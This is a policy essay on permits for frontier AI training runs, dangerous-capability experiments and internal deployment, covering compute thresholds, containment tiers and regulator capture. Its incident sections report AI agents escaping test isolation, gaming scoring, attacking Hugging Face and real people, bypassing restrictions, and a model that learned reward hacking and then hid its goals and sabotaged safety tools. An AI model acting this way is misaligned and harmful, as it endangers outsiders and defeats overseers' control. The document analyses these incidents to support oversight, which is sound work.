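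Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it can add ability after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Counting the computation it used helps, but a FLOP of one kind of training may add more ability than a FLOP of another. Counting it also means that a model can pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after it already exists, for example if pretraining took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning months later.

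In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model can keep much of the large one's performance, so the computation in its own training run is a poor measure of what it can do. A law could count the large model's computation too, but officials would then have to trace where the training data came from.

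A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. The existing thresholds don't count this extra computation, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Finally, a developer can split a run across several sites, each too small to attract attention, which weakens the condition about large clusters.

### Other possible triggers

Computation is still a useful trigger, because a very large run is a good reason to look closely. But the alternatives fail in different cases, which is an argument for using more than one trigger.

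| Trigger | Can officials apply it before training? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes, from the planned size and data | Efficient models, and abilities added by other means |
| Skill at predicting text | No, they need at least a partly trained model | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Tested capability | No, they need a model to test | Abilities that the tests do not draw out |
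| The developer's spending | Yes | A small developer with a dangerous model |
| Expected outcome | Yes, if they trust the forecast | Surprises and dishonest forecasts |

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Because loss falls with better methods as well as more chips, a researcher at the evaluator METR considers it a much better guide than computation alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

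A limit on pre-training loss would be hard to turn into law. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, so its loss per token looks lower even if the models are equally good. A developer could also make a model's measured loss worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to notice a trick that crude, but they worry more about subtle ones. They still support a limit as part of a broader set of rules.

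Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an ability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

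Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan admits this evidence is preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

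Triggers based on tested capability have the same problem. They are the most direct triggers, because the public cares about what a model can do, not how much compute went into it. The European Commission can already decide that a model has "high impact capabilities" without relying on its compute threshold. But a model can be tested only after at least some of the training, and the results can be misleading if it behaves differently under test. Capability tests are better suited to deciding whether a run should continue than whether it should start.

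Spending is easy to find out in advance. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI rules, would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because developers must meet both conditions, a company that spends $5 billion a year on training but never uses more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP on one model would not be covered. ARI recognizes that computation is an imperfect measure and wants regulators to review the threshold and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

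American gain-of-function policy has moved from lists of organisms to a list of dangerous outcomes. An AI rule could similarly require a permit for any run that a developer expects, or reasonably should expect, to produce a model that can carry out a major cyberattack with little help. This would cover efficient models that a compute threshold would miss. But the developer would make the first judgment, as biologists do, and would have a reason to predict that the model will be weak.

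It is probably safest to require a permit when a run meets any one of several triggers. A company that spends more than $100 million a year on training could register every run above 10^25 FLOP, along with any smaller run that it expects to produce a dangerous ability. Every developer would need a permit for a run above 10^26 FLOP, and a company that spends this much would also need one if its forecast of a run's abilities reached a published danger level. The lower threshold for registration matters because officials need to receive a forecast before they can question it.

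### Models that never reach the public

A permit at release would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would not cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

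Anthropic's own figures support the report. According to 机器之心, the company's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its ability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

If only release required a permit, a company that expected a refusal could keep the model and use it to do AI research. The public would get no benefit from the model's other uses and would still face the risk of theft or loss of control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. The legislation has started to address internal use, but unevenly. FRONTIER's July text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which leaves out use by a company's own staff. However, a large developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it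 decides whether to use a model internally. ARI's plan applies the same safety standards to internal and public use.

### A permit in five stages

A permit for an AI model could have more steps than a reactor's construction permit and operating license, so that officials approve each step using the evidence available at the time. *Certified Safe* proposes most of the stages below, although its formal approvals are mostly for training and deployment. The stages below also include a separate decision on internal use.

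| Stage | What the developer supplies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Planned computation, data, location and purpose | The developer carries on planning without waiting |
| Start of training | A forecast of the model's abilities, safety measures and proof of security at the data center | Officials grant or refuse a permit to train |
| Checkpoints | Test results from copies of the partly trained model | Training continues, or pauses if the results are far from the forecast |
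| Internal use | Tests of the finished model, a list of the systems it can reach, and plans for monitoring it | Staff may begin ordinary work with it |
| Release | Evidence that the model meets requirements agreed during training | Customers may use it, under stated conditions |

The forecast connects the second stage to the third. Suppose the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model predicts that it will complete 20% to 30% of a set of hacking tasks after a third of its training, and 50% to 60% by the end. At the first checkpoint it completes 28%, and training continues. If it had completed 55%, it would already have reached the range predicted for the end, with two thirds of the training still to come. The developer would then have to stop, explain or at least revise its forecast, and show that its security was good enough for a much stronger model.

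*Certified Safe* argues that this would encourage honest forecasts, because a developer would pay for security it doesn't need if it overestimated its model's ability and risk an expensive pause if it underestimated it. The incentive is imperfect, since a company in a hurry might risk a later pause to get an easy approval now. Officials could reduce this temptation by comparing each company's past forecasts with its results and requiring more frequent tests from any company that often underestimates ability.

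A model that has only been pretrained follows instructions poorly, so testers need to give it a little extra training to find out what it can do. The checkpoints also have to continue through reinforcement learning, or the developer could pass every test during pretraining and add the dangerous ability afterwards.

The evidence is different for internal use because the users are the developer's own staff and software. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose a model's capabilities, how they use it, the safety measures around it, and who governs it. Dario Amodei has suggested that a company wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, so that evaluators could test it first.

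A rule would also have to say when internal use begins, because testing a model means using it. Internal use could reasonably begin when the model gets access to the company's real code, accounts or network. But the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in 2026 were in training and evaluations, which would come before that point. The permit to train therefore needs its own conditions on isolating the model, and inspectors need to test whether the isolation works.

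The most evidence is available at release, but a standard for release is hard to write. *Certified Safe* calls for requirements as concrete as those for aircraft, where emergency lighting must last for at least ten minutes after a landing, which anyone can check by timing it. No test that simple shows that a model won't deceive its operators, so an AI permit would rely more on judgment than an aircraft certificate does. Officials could still set numerical limits where tests are good and require stronger safeguards where the tests are not.

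### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors could check the amount of computation a developer declares against its hardware and logs. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and training uses 40% of that capacity on average. The chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so a declared run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP should take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. If the logs show the chips training the model at that rate for 70 days, the developer would have to explain whether the run was twice as large as declared or some of the work belonged to something else.

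This check requires knowing where the chips are. Frontier-scale data centers use too much electricity and land to hide, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, so officials can find them from power records and satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to find. The paper recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, examining company accounts, and relying on whistleblowers.

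Finding a data center does not reveal what it is being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an operator could make it hard to tell whether the center is training a model or running one for customers. Inspectors could learn more with closer access, but this would expose private data and trade secrets. One possible fix is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because large training runs need to exchange more data than running a model does. The paper describes the idea as promising but lists many drawbacks, and better methods for training across distant sites would make the limit less effective.

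*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several independent layers of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself. If a developer or government defeated the mechanisms built into the chips, for example, another layer could still catch the violation. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) finds that most plans for stopping dangerous AI work depend on measures at an early stage of development. It recommends starting to track chips soon because tracking them will get harder.

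A domestic permit is easier to enforce than a treaty between rivals. An American regulator could enter an American company's buildings, read its invoices, interview its engineers and punish it for lying. It could therefore begin without monitoring hardware built into the company's chips.

| What officials want to know | Best available evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation a run used | Chip counts, electricity use and training logs | Undeclared sites, or other work mixed in |
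| Whether the developer followed its plan | Saved copies of the model, data records and staff interviews | Altered logs, or records too large to read in full |
| What the model can do | Tests that inspectors run themselves | Hidden or untested abilities |
| Who or what uses it internally | Access records and logs of the model's actions | Use through accounts that nobody declared |

Logs are most useful when inspectors can compare them with records the developer can't easily change, such as a power company's. Inspectors could also repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy and see whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

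For the last two rows, inspectors probably have to work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. ARI wants government examiners to supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. A permit could require such access, so that a company could not withdraw it when evaluators found something serious.

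### Cost and delay

American drug reviewers take six to ten months to decide on an application after the trials finish. A review that long would suit AI poorly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, so a six-month wait would have delayed the first model's release until months after its successor was ready.

The stages can overlap with work the developer has to do anyway. Officials could review the training plan while engineers prepare the data, and agree on the release requirements during the months of training, as *Certified Safe* suggests. Suppose four checkpoints stop training for two days each, and a 30-day review begins when training ends, with a decision on internal use after 14 days. These reviews would delay the model's release by 38 days. Holding the same reviews one after another would delay it by 82 days, with 30 before training, eight at checkpoints,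 14 before internal use and 30 before release.

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A well-run permit process could delay a developer for about as long as this voluntary pause. A badly run one could take far longer, and nothing in the American nuclear record suggests that officials would reliably meet their deadlines.

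Idle chips would add to the cost. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so eight days of checkpoints would cost about $38 million if the developer had no other use for the chips. Usually it could use them to run smaller experiments or serve customers. An unjustified pause of several months would be much more expensive. Under a useful safeguard in ARI's plan, emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. A checkpoint pause could have a similar limit, unless the developer had failed to supply the test results.

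A low threshold also creates more applications, and a regulator with too many harmless ones to review will be slow to review the dangerous ones. This is the best reason to make registration easy and automatic, and to require permits only for runs that exceed a higher threshold or have a worrying forecast.

Delay can also make the forecast outdated. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep discovering better training methods while a limit holds back their models, the unused discoveries will build up and allow a sudden jump when the limit is lifted. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that waits three months for its permit can get about a third more out of the same computation, so its original forecast will be too low. A training permit should therefore expire if the developer does not start soon, and a developer that changes its methods while waiting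 should have to submit a new forecast.

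## Which AI experiments might need permits of their own?

The amount of computation used is a reasonable guide to which training runs deserve attention, but it is little help in identifying dangerous experiments. An experiment's danger depends on what the model can do, what it can reach, and which safeguards the researchers have switched off. A huge training run on isolated computers could finish without harming anyone, and a short test of the finished model could then damage another company's systems if somebody leaves the internet connected.

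Some experiments involve no further training, so they add nothing to a model's training total, and others add very little. For example, the model with 200 billion parameters took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If a researcher trains it further on 10 million tokens of specialized text, the same formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, one-millionth of the original run. That may be enough to undo a safeguard. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous data out of the training set. It found that the filtering was effective but might not survive further training.

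### Four kinds of experiment

The most common type of experiment that might need its own permit is a test with safeguards removed. Released models normally have filters that block dangerous requests, and testers turn these filters off to learn what an attacker who got past them could do. This also removes some of the protection for bystanders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

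Researchers also train models to misbehave to study how deception starts and whether anyone can detect it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. Such work is fairly safe with a weak model that can't reach anything important, but much less safe with a strong one that can edit the company's code.

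A third kind of experiment makes a model better at biology or hacking, by training it further or connecting it to specialized tools. The researchers may want to know how much an attacker could improve a stolen model, but they have to build the improved model themselves to find out.

Finally, companies use AI agents to do AI research. An agent that designs training runs needs access to code, data and a lot of computing power, and a mistake or act of sabotage could carry over into the next model. This research is hard to regulate one experiment at a time because it is becoming routine. Most of the conditions would fit better in the permit for internal use. A separate permit makes sense when agents could change how a frontier model is trained without a person approving each change.

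### Three tests that affected outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

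Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The attack did not help their scores, because OpenAI's scoring software did not run the check they were trying to defeat, but they did obtain some of Hugging Face's private data.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted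 security staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, sometimes with the developers' filters off. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

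The behavior began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered soon enough as they improved.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Testers therefore cannot treat a model's apparent understanding of the limits as a safeguard.

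Anthropic's own tests failed differently. Anthropic reported in September that in four cases, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet during hacking tests from an outside partner, although Claude had been told it had no access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

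A question about internet access on the permit application would have revealed the risk in AISI's test, but probably not in the other two, because OpenAI and Anthropic's partner would both have answered no. OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, but the agents combined software flaws that nobody had known about. Inspectors would need to attack the test environment themselves, and the permit would need conditions that limit the damage if the isolation still failed.

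### Is this like gain-of-function research?

In both Ron Fouchier's ferret experiments and a hacking test, researchers create a hazardous situation to learn from it, and some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take it.

Fouchier's group made a virus that had not existed before, while a hacking test usually measures an ability the model already has. Refusing a permit for the virus experiment would prevent the virus from being made, but refusing one for the test would leave the model just as capable and its developer knowing less about it. This is a strong reason not to copy the 2026 pathogen policy's funding ban for tests of existing abilities. It doesn't apply to experiments that add a dangerous ability or train a model to misbehave, which are much closer to gain-of-function research.

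A virus also spreads by itself, so a laboratory cannot stop an epidemic by ending its experiment. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their runs, and it then encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). This difference would disappear if a model copied its own weights to computers elsewhere, so the weights need stronger protection than anything else in the experiment.

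AI is worse in one respect because it is easier to copy. A thief needs a laboratory and skill to grow a stolen virus sample, but can make perfect copies of a stolen model's weights at almost no cost, although running a frontier model still takes expensive hardware. Containing one dangerous model may also help only for a limited time, since OpenAI expects many others, including open models, to reach comparable abilities soon. By contrast, a pathogen that scientists decline to make might never arise in nature.

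### Containment in three tiers

NIH matched its biological containment levels to the hazard of each experiment. An AI version could match technical barriers to what a model might do with its safeguards off. Existing guidance for testers is voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's help in developing standards but does not seek to impose any. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to limit what agents can access and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

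A compulsory scheme could combine this advice with the changes that companies and AISI made after their incidents:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical experiment | A weak model trained to lie, or a frontier model answering written questions | A frontier model using tools with its safeguards reduced | The same test on a model that may be able to break into well-defended systems or help cause an epidemic, or training meant to add such an ability |
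| Permission | None | A license for the laboratory | A license for the laboratory and a permit for the experiment |
| Isolation | Ordinary company security | Approved internet addresses only, and nothing shared between runs | Separate machines with no route to the internet or the company's other networks |
| Monitoring | Saved logs | Live monitoring, and staff who can stop the run | The same, plus software that blocks suspicious actions before they happen |
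| Access to weights | Ordinary staff access | Named staff | A few named staff, with the weights encrypted when not in use |
| Incident notice | Yearly summary | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours, with the experiment stopped until officials agree to a restart |
| Independent review | None | Spot checks | Before the experiment, and after any breach of isolation |

Companies already have some of these controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

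The duty to give notice has to include near misses. The unauthorized internet access in May apparently hurt nobody outside OpenAI, but a report at the time would have given officials about six weeks to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face.

Independent review is the control that companies are least able to provide for themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had three researchers at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, and its own response to the incident was outside their scope. It could also remove non-public information from their findings. METR praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that, in some drafting decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers. Reviewers would have less reason to worry about this if a permit required the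 review.

Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Containment under the tiers would therefore reduce the danger of a badly behaved model, but developers would still need to train models that behave better.

### One project, from questions to training

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could break into a hospital's network. Its researchers first ask the model written questions about computer security, without giving it any tools. This is a tier 1 experiment, so they can begin the same day.

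The model does well, so staff build a simulated hospital network and let the model attack it with the usual filters off. The company's license covers this tier 2 test. They copy all the necessary software into the test environment beforehand, so the agents have no reason to contact an outside service. They also check that each task has a solution, since impossible or badly specified tasks contributed to both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents.

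OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, so a test that uses $2 million of computing would need about $400,000 more.

The model takes over the simulated network in 30 of 40 attempts, compared with eight for the company's previous model. Any further hacking tests now belong in tier 3. The researchers next want to train a copy of the model on more hacking tasks, to learn how dangerous it could become if someone stole it and did the same. They must apply for a permit, explain why they can't answer the question with a weaker model, and say when they will delete the copy. Reviewers try to break out of the test environment before approving the work.

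On the third day, the monitoring software blocks an agent from reading another agent's files. Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that this is a false alarm, so they stop the experiment and notify the regulator that afternoon. Outside reviewers find a storage folder shared between the agents by mistake. The company removes it, and the experiment resumes a week later.

### Would permits slow down safety research?

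The best objection to these permits is that they could punish the people who look for danger. If a company needs permission to test a model's worst behavior but not to leave it untested, it can save time by not testing. Outside testers would be especially vulnerable. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so a company that disliked the paperwork could stop cooperating. The pathogen rules also appear to have hurt anthrax research, which is another reason to take the objection seriously.

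Tighter containment delayed research at AISI and OpenAI in 2026. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and took about two months to resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". No regulator caused these delays. They resulted from incidents that better containment might have prevented, so a permit that required it could prevent some delays as well as cause others.

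The law can avoid much of the perverse incentive not to test by setting the tier according to the model's abilities and access, whatever the researchers' purpose. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission during ordinary training, when nobody was trying to measure their worst behavior. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. A similar legal rule would apply equally to teams improving a model and teams testing its safety. Requiring test results for a release permit would also keep companies from gaining by skipping tests.

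A general license for trusted laboratories would remove most of the waiting. After an inspection, a laboratory could run tier 2 experiments without seeking approval for each one, as long as it kept records and reported incidents. Good intentions should not be enough to qualify, since AISI exists to make AI safer and its test still went wrong. The license should also cover only models up to a stated level of ability. Otherwise a laboratory could repeat AISI's mistake of applying an old judgment about internet access to a much stronger model.

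Tier 3 applications need a quicker answer than the 90 days that the 2026 pathogen policy allows for a recommendation. Ten working days might be enough for a complete application. The limit could be two days when defenders urgently need to know whether attackers could use a new technique. Officials could also review safety research before other applications, much as OpenAI moved its safety work to its new secure systems before other projects.

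Suppose a company runs 200 dangerous-capability experiments a year. A 30-day review of each would add a total of 6,000 days of waiting. If 150 are in tier 1 and the license covers another 40, only the remaining ten need a review, and at 14 days each the total falls to 140 days.

The exemption for low-risk work should include most university research on small public models. Rules on access to weights would be pointless for these models because anyone can already download the weights. Isolation still matters if a public model is capable enough, because an agent that attacks a stranger's computer does the same damage whether or not its weights are public.

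## Who should grant AI permits, and how could capture be limited?

Someone outside the company has to decide whether a training run or a tier 3 experiment may go ahead. Three of the four proposals in Congress would create the regulator inside the Commerce Department. A security agency, an independent commission, private auditors or an international body could also grant the permits.

| Licensor | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Openness |
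|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department office | Already tests models | Weak, because the president can direct it and the department promotes business | Good, with enough staff | Good, if the law requires publication |
| Security agency | Strong on hacking, weaker elsewhere | Stronger against companies than against the president | Good | Poor |
| New commission | Has to be hired | Weaker than it was before June 2026 | Slow to start | Good, with public votes and opinions |
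| Private auditors | Can match industry salaries | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Good, once enough firms exist | Limited by trade secrets |
| International body | Borrowed from member states | Strong against any one company, weak against powerful states | Worst | Depends on the treaty |

### Commerce or a security agency?

The Commerce Department already has relevant experience. Its testing center has agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and has updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI*. Smith notes that the department also knows the hardware because it runs export controls on it.

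The Commerce Department exists partly to help American companies sell things. An AI licensing office there would have a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's, at least near the top of the department. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the secretary of commerce would appoint the head of the office, so the Senate would have no vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

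The National Security Agency has skilled hackers and can handle classified tests, but it has less reason to know about pandemics and rarely explains itself in public. Smith suggests the Energy Department as another option, because it has the national laboratories, very large computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Either agency would be more useful advising on permits than granting them. It could run the classified tests and pass the results to an office that has to publish its decisions.

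### Can a commission still be independent?

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling weakens what had been the obvious protection against political pressure, a commission whose members the president could not fire without a good reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer give that protection to any commission that exercises executive power. Executive power includes writing rules for private companies, judging violations and suing in the government's name, and an AI licensor would at least need to write rules.

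The court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could not claim.

Rules requiring members from both parties have also become much less effective. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission and left their seats empty, so only Republicans remain.

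Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Suppose an AI commission has five members and needs four votes for any decision. If the president fires two and doesn't replace them, the other three can't decide anything. A president could therefore block every new frontier model under a law like MONITOR, which requires approval before release, or allow every model to be released under a law like SAFE AI, which only lets officials block dangerous ones.

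Even without job security, a separate agency has the advantage of having no duty to promote the industry. But Mark and Scher warn that creating one could take years. It seems more practical to start in Commerce, where the testers already are, and to forbid the licensing office by law from taking instructions from officials who promote exports or investment. That protection would be weaker than the old kind, and its effectiveness would depend heavily on whether outsiders could see when somebody ignored it.

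### Private auditors and international inspectors

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) prohibits a large developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor. If an auditor earns $10 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the client for ten years, a harsh first report puts the remaining $90 million at risk, even though no single payment depends on the findings.

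The developer could also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security. Some restriction is reasonable, since detailed notes about a model could be stolen, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding the developer disputes.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must do the checking first because no independent market for it exists yet. Private firms could gradually take over, with the government approving them and keeping the power to act when they fail. Starting with government is the better order. Auditors can supply evidence, but a public body should decide on permits, because a court can review its reasons and voters can eventually replace the people who run it.

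An international licensor is the least realistic choice for now, because no government has offered to let an international body refuse its companies permission to train a model. The closest precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear material under agreements with governments, but national regulators license the reactors. An AI equivalent could check that countries apply similar rules, which would help ease their fear of falling behind.

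### Which routes to capture exist in AI?

Three arrangements from the earlier regimes have parallels in AI: an applicants' association vetted license requests, a funding agency judged the danger of the research it funded, and experts with a stake in the work wrote the definitions.

Developers write many of the safety rules they follow, although no developers' association vets applications. ARI says that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened their own safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented this. The Commerce Department would come closest to repeating the funder's conflict of interest.

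Companies could probably capture a permit system most easily through its definitions, because they hold most of the evidence. Until Anthropic's disclosure in December, outsiders could not know how few of its models a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover. That disclosure supported stricter rules for Anthropic itself, but another company could release only the figures that favor an exemption.

An exemption alone does not prove capture. After the White House met with large technology companies in August, details emerged of a plan to exempt lower-cost open models from the government's review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would help competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most affected by the review. It might reflect lobbying by others, or a judgment that lower-cost models are less dangerous.

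AI companies and their investors are trying to influence the rules. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors more regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this spending is evidence of intent on both sides, but proving capture would also require evidence that the money moved policy away from the public interest.

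People move between companies and government too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which became Commerce's testing center, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. A regulator that refused to hire such people would know too little, since Smith finds that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and universities. But officials who hope to work for a developer later may avoid decisions that would annoy it.

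The regulator's dependence on company data may matter more than any of this. The Commerce Department tests models by agreement, so a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating. A permit law would give the regulator more leverage, because a developer that withheld its model would not get a permit.

### When the White House controls the licensor

A licensor can also fail by serving the president. The technology industry had strongly backed Trump, but by late June his administration's vetting plans had some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies had not secured predictable rules through their donations and access.

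In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at Commerce's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article does not show that anyone changed a test result. But an informal reporting line is hard to oversee because it leaves no order for Congress or a court to examine.

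The secrecy of the current review makes this worse. Suppose officials clear one company's model in ten days and hold a rival's for sixty. Unless the criteria and results are public, outsiders can't check whether the second model was more dangerous or the delay was a favor to a donor. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If officials hold to that, a company they have asked to wait has no refusal to appeal.

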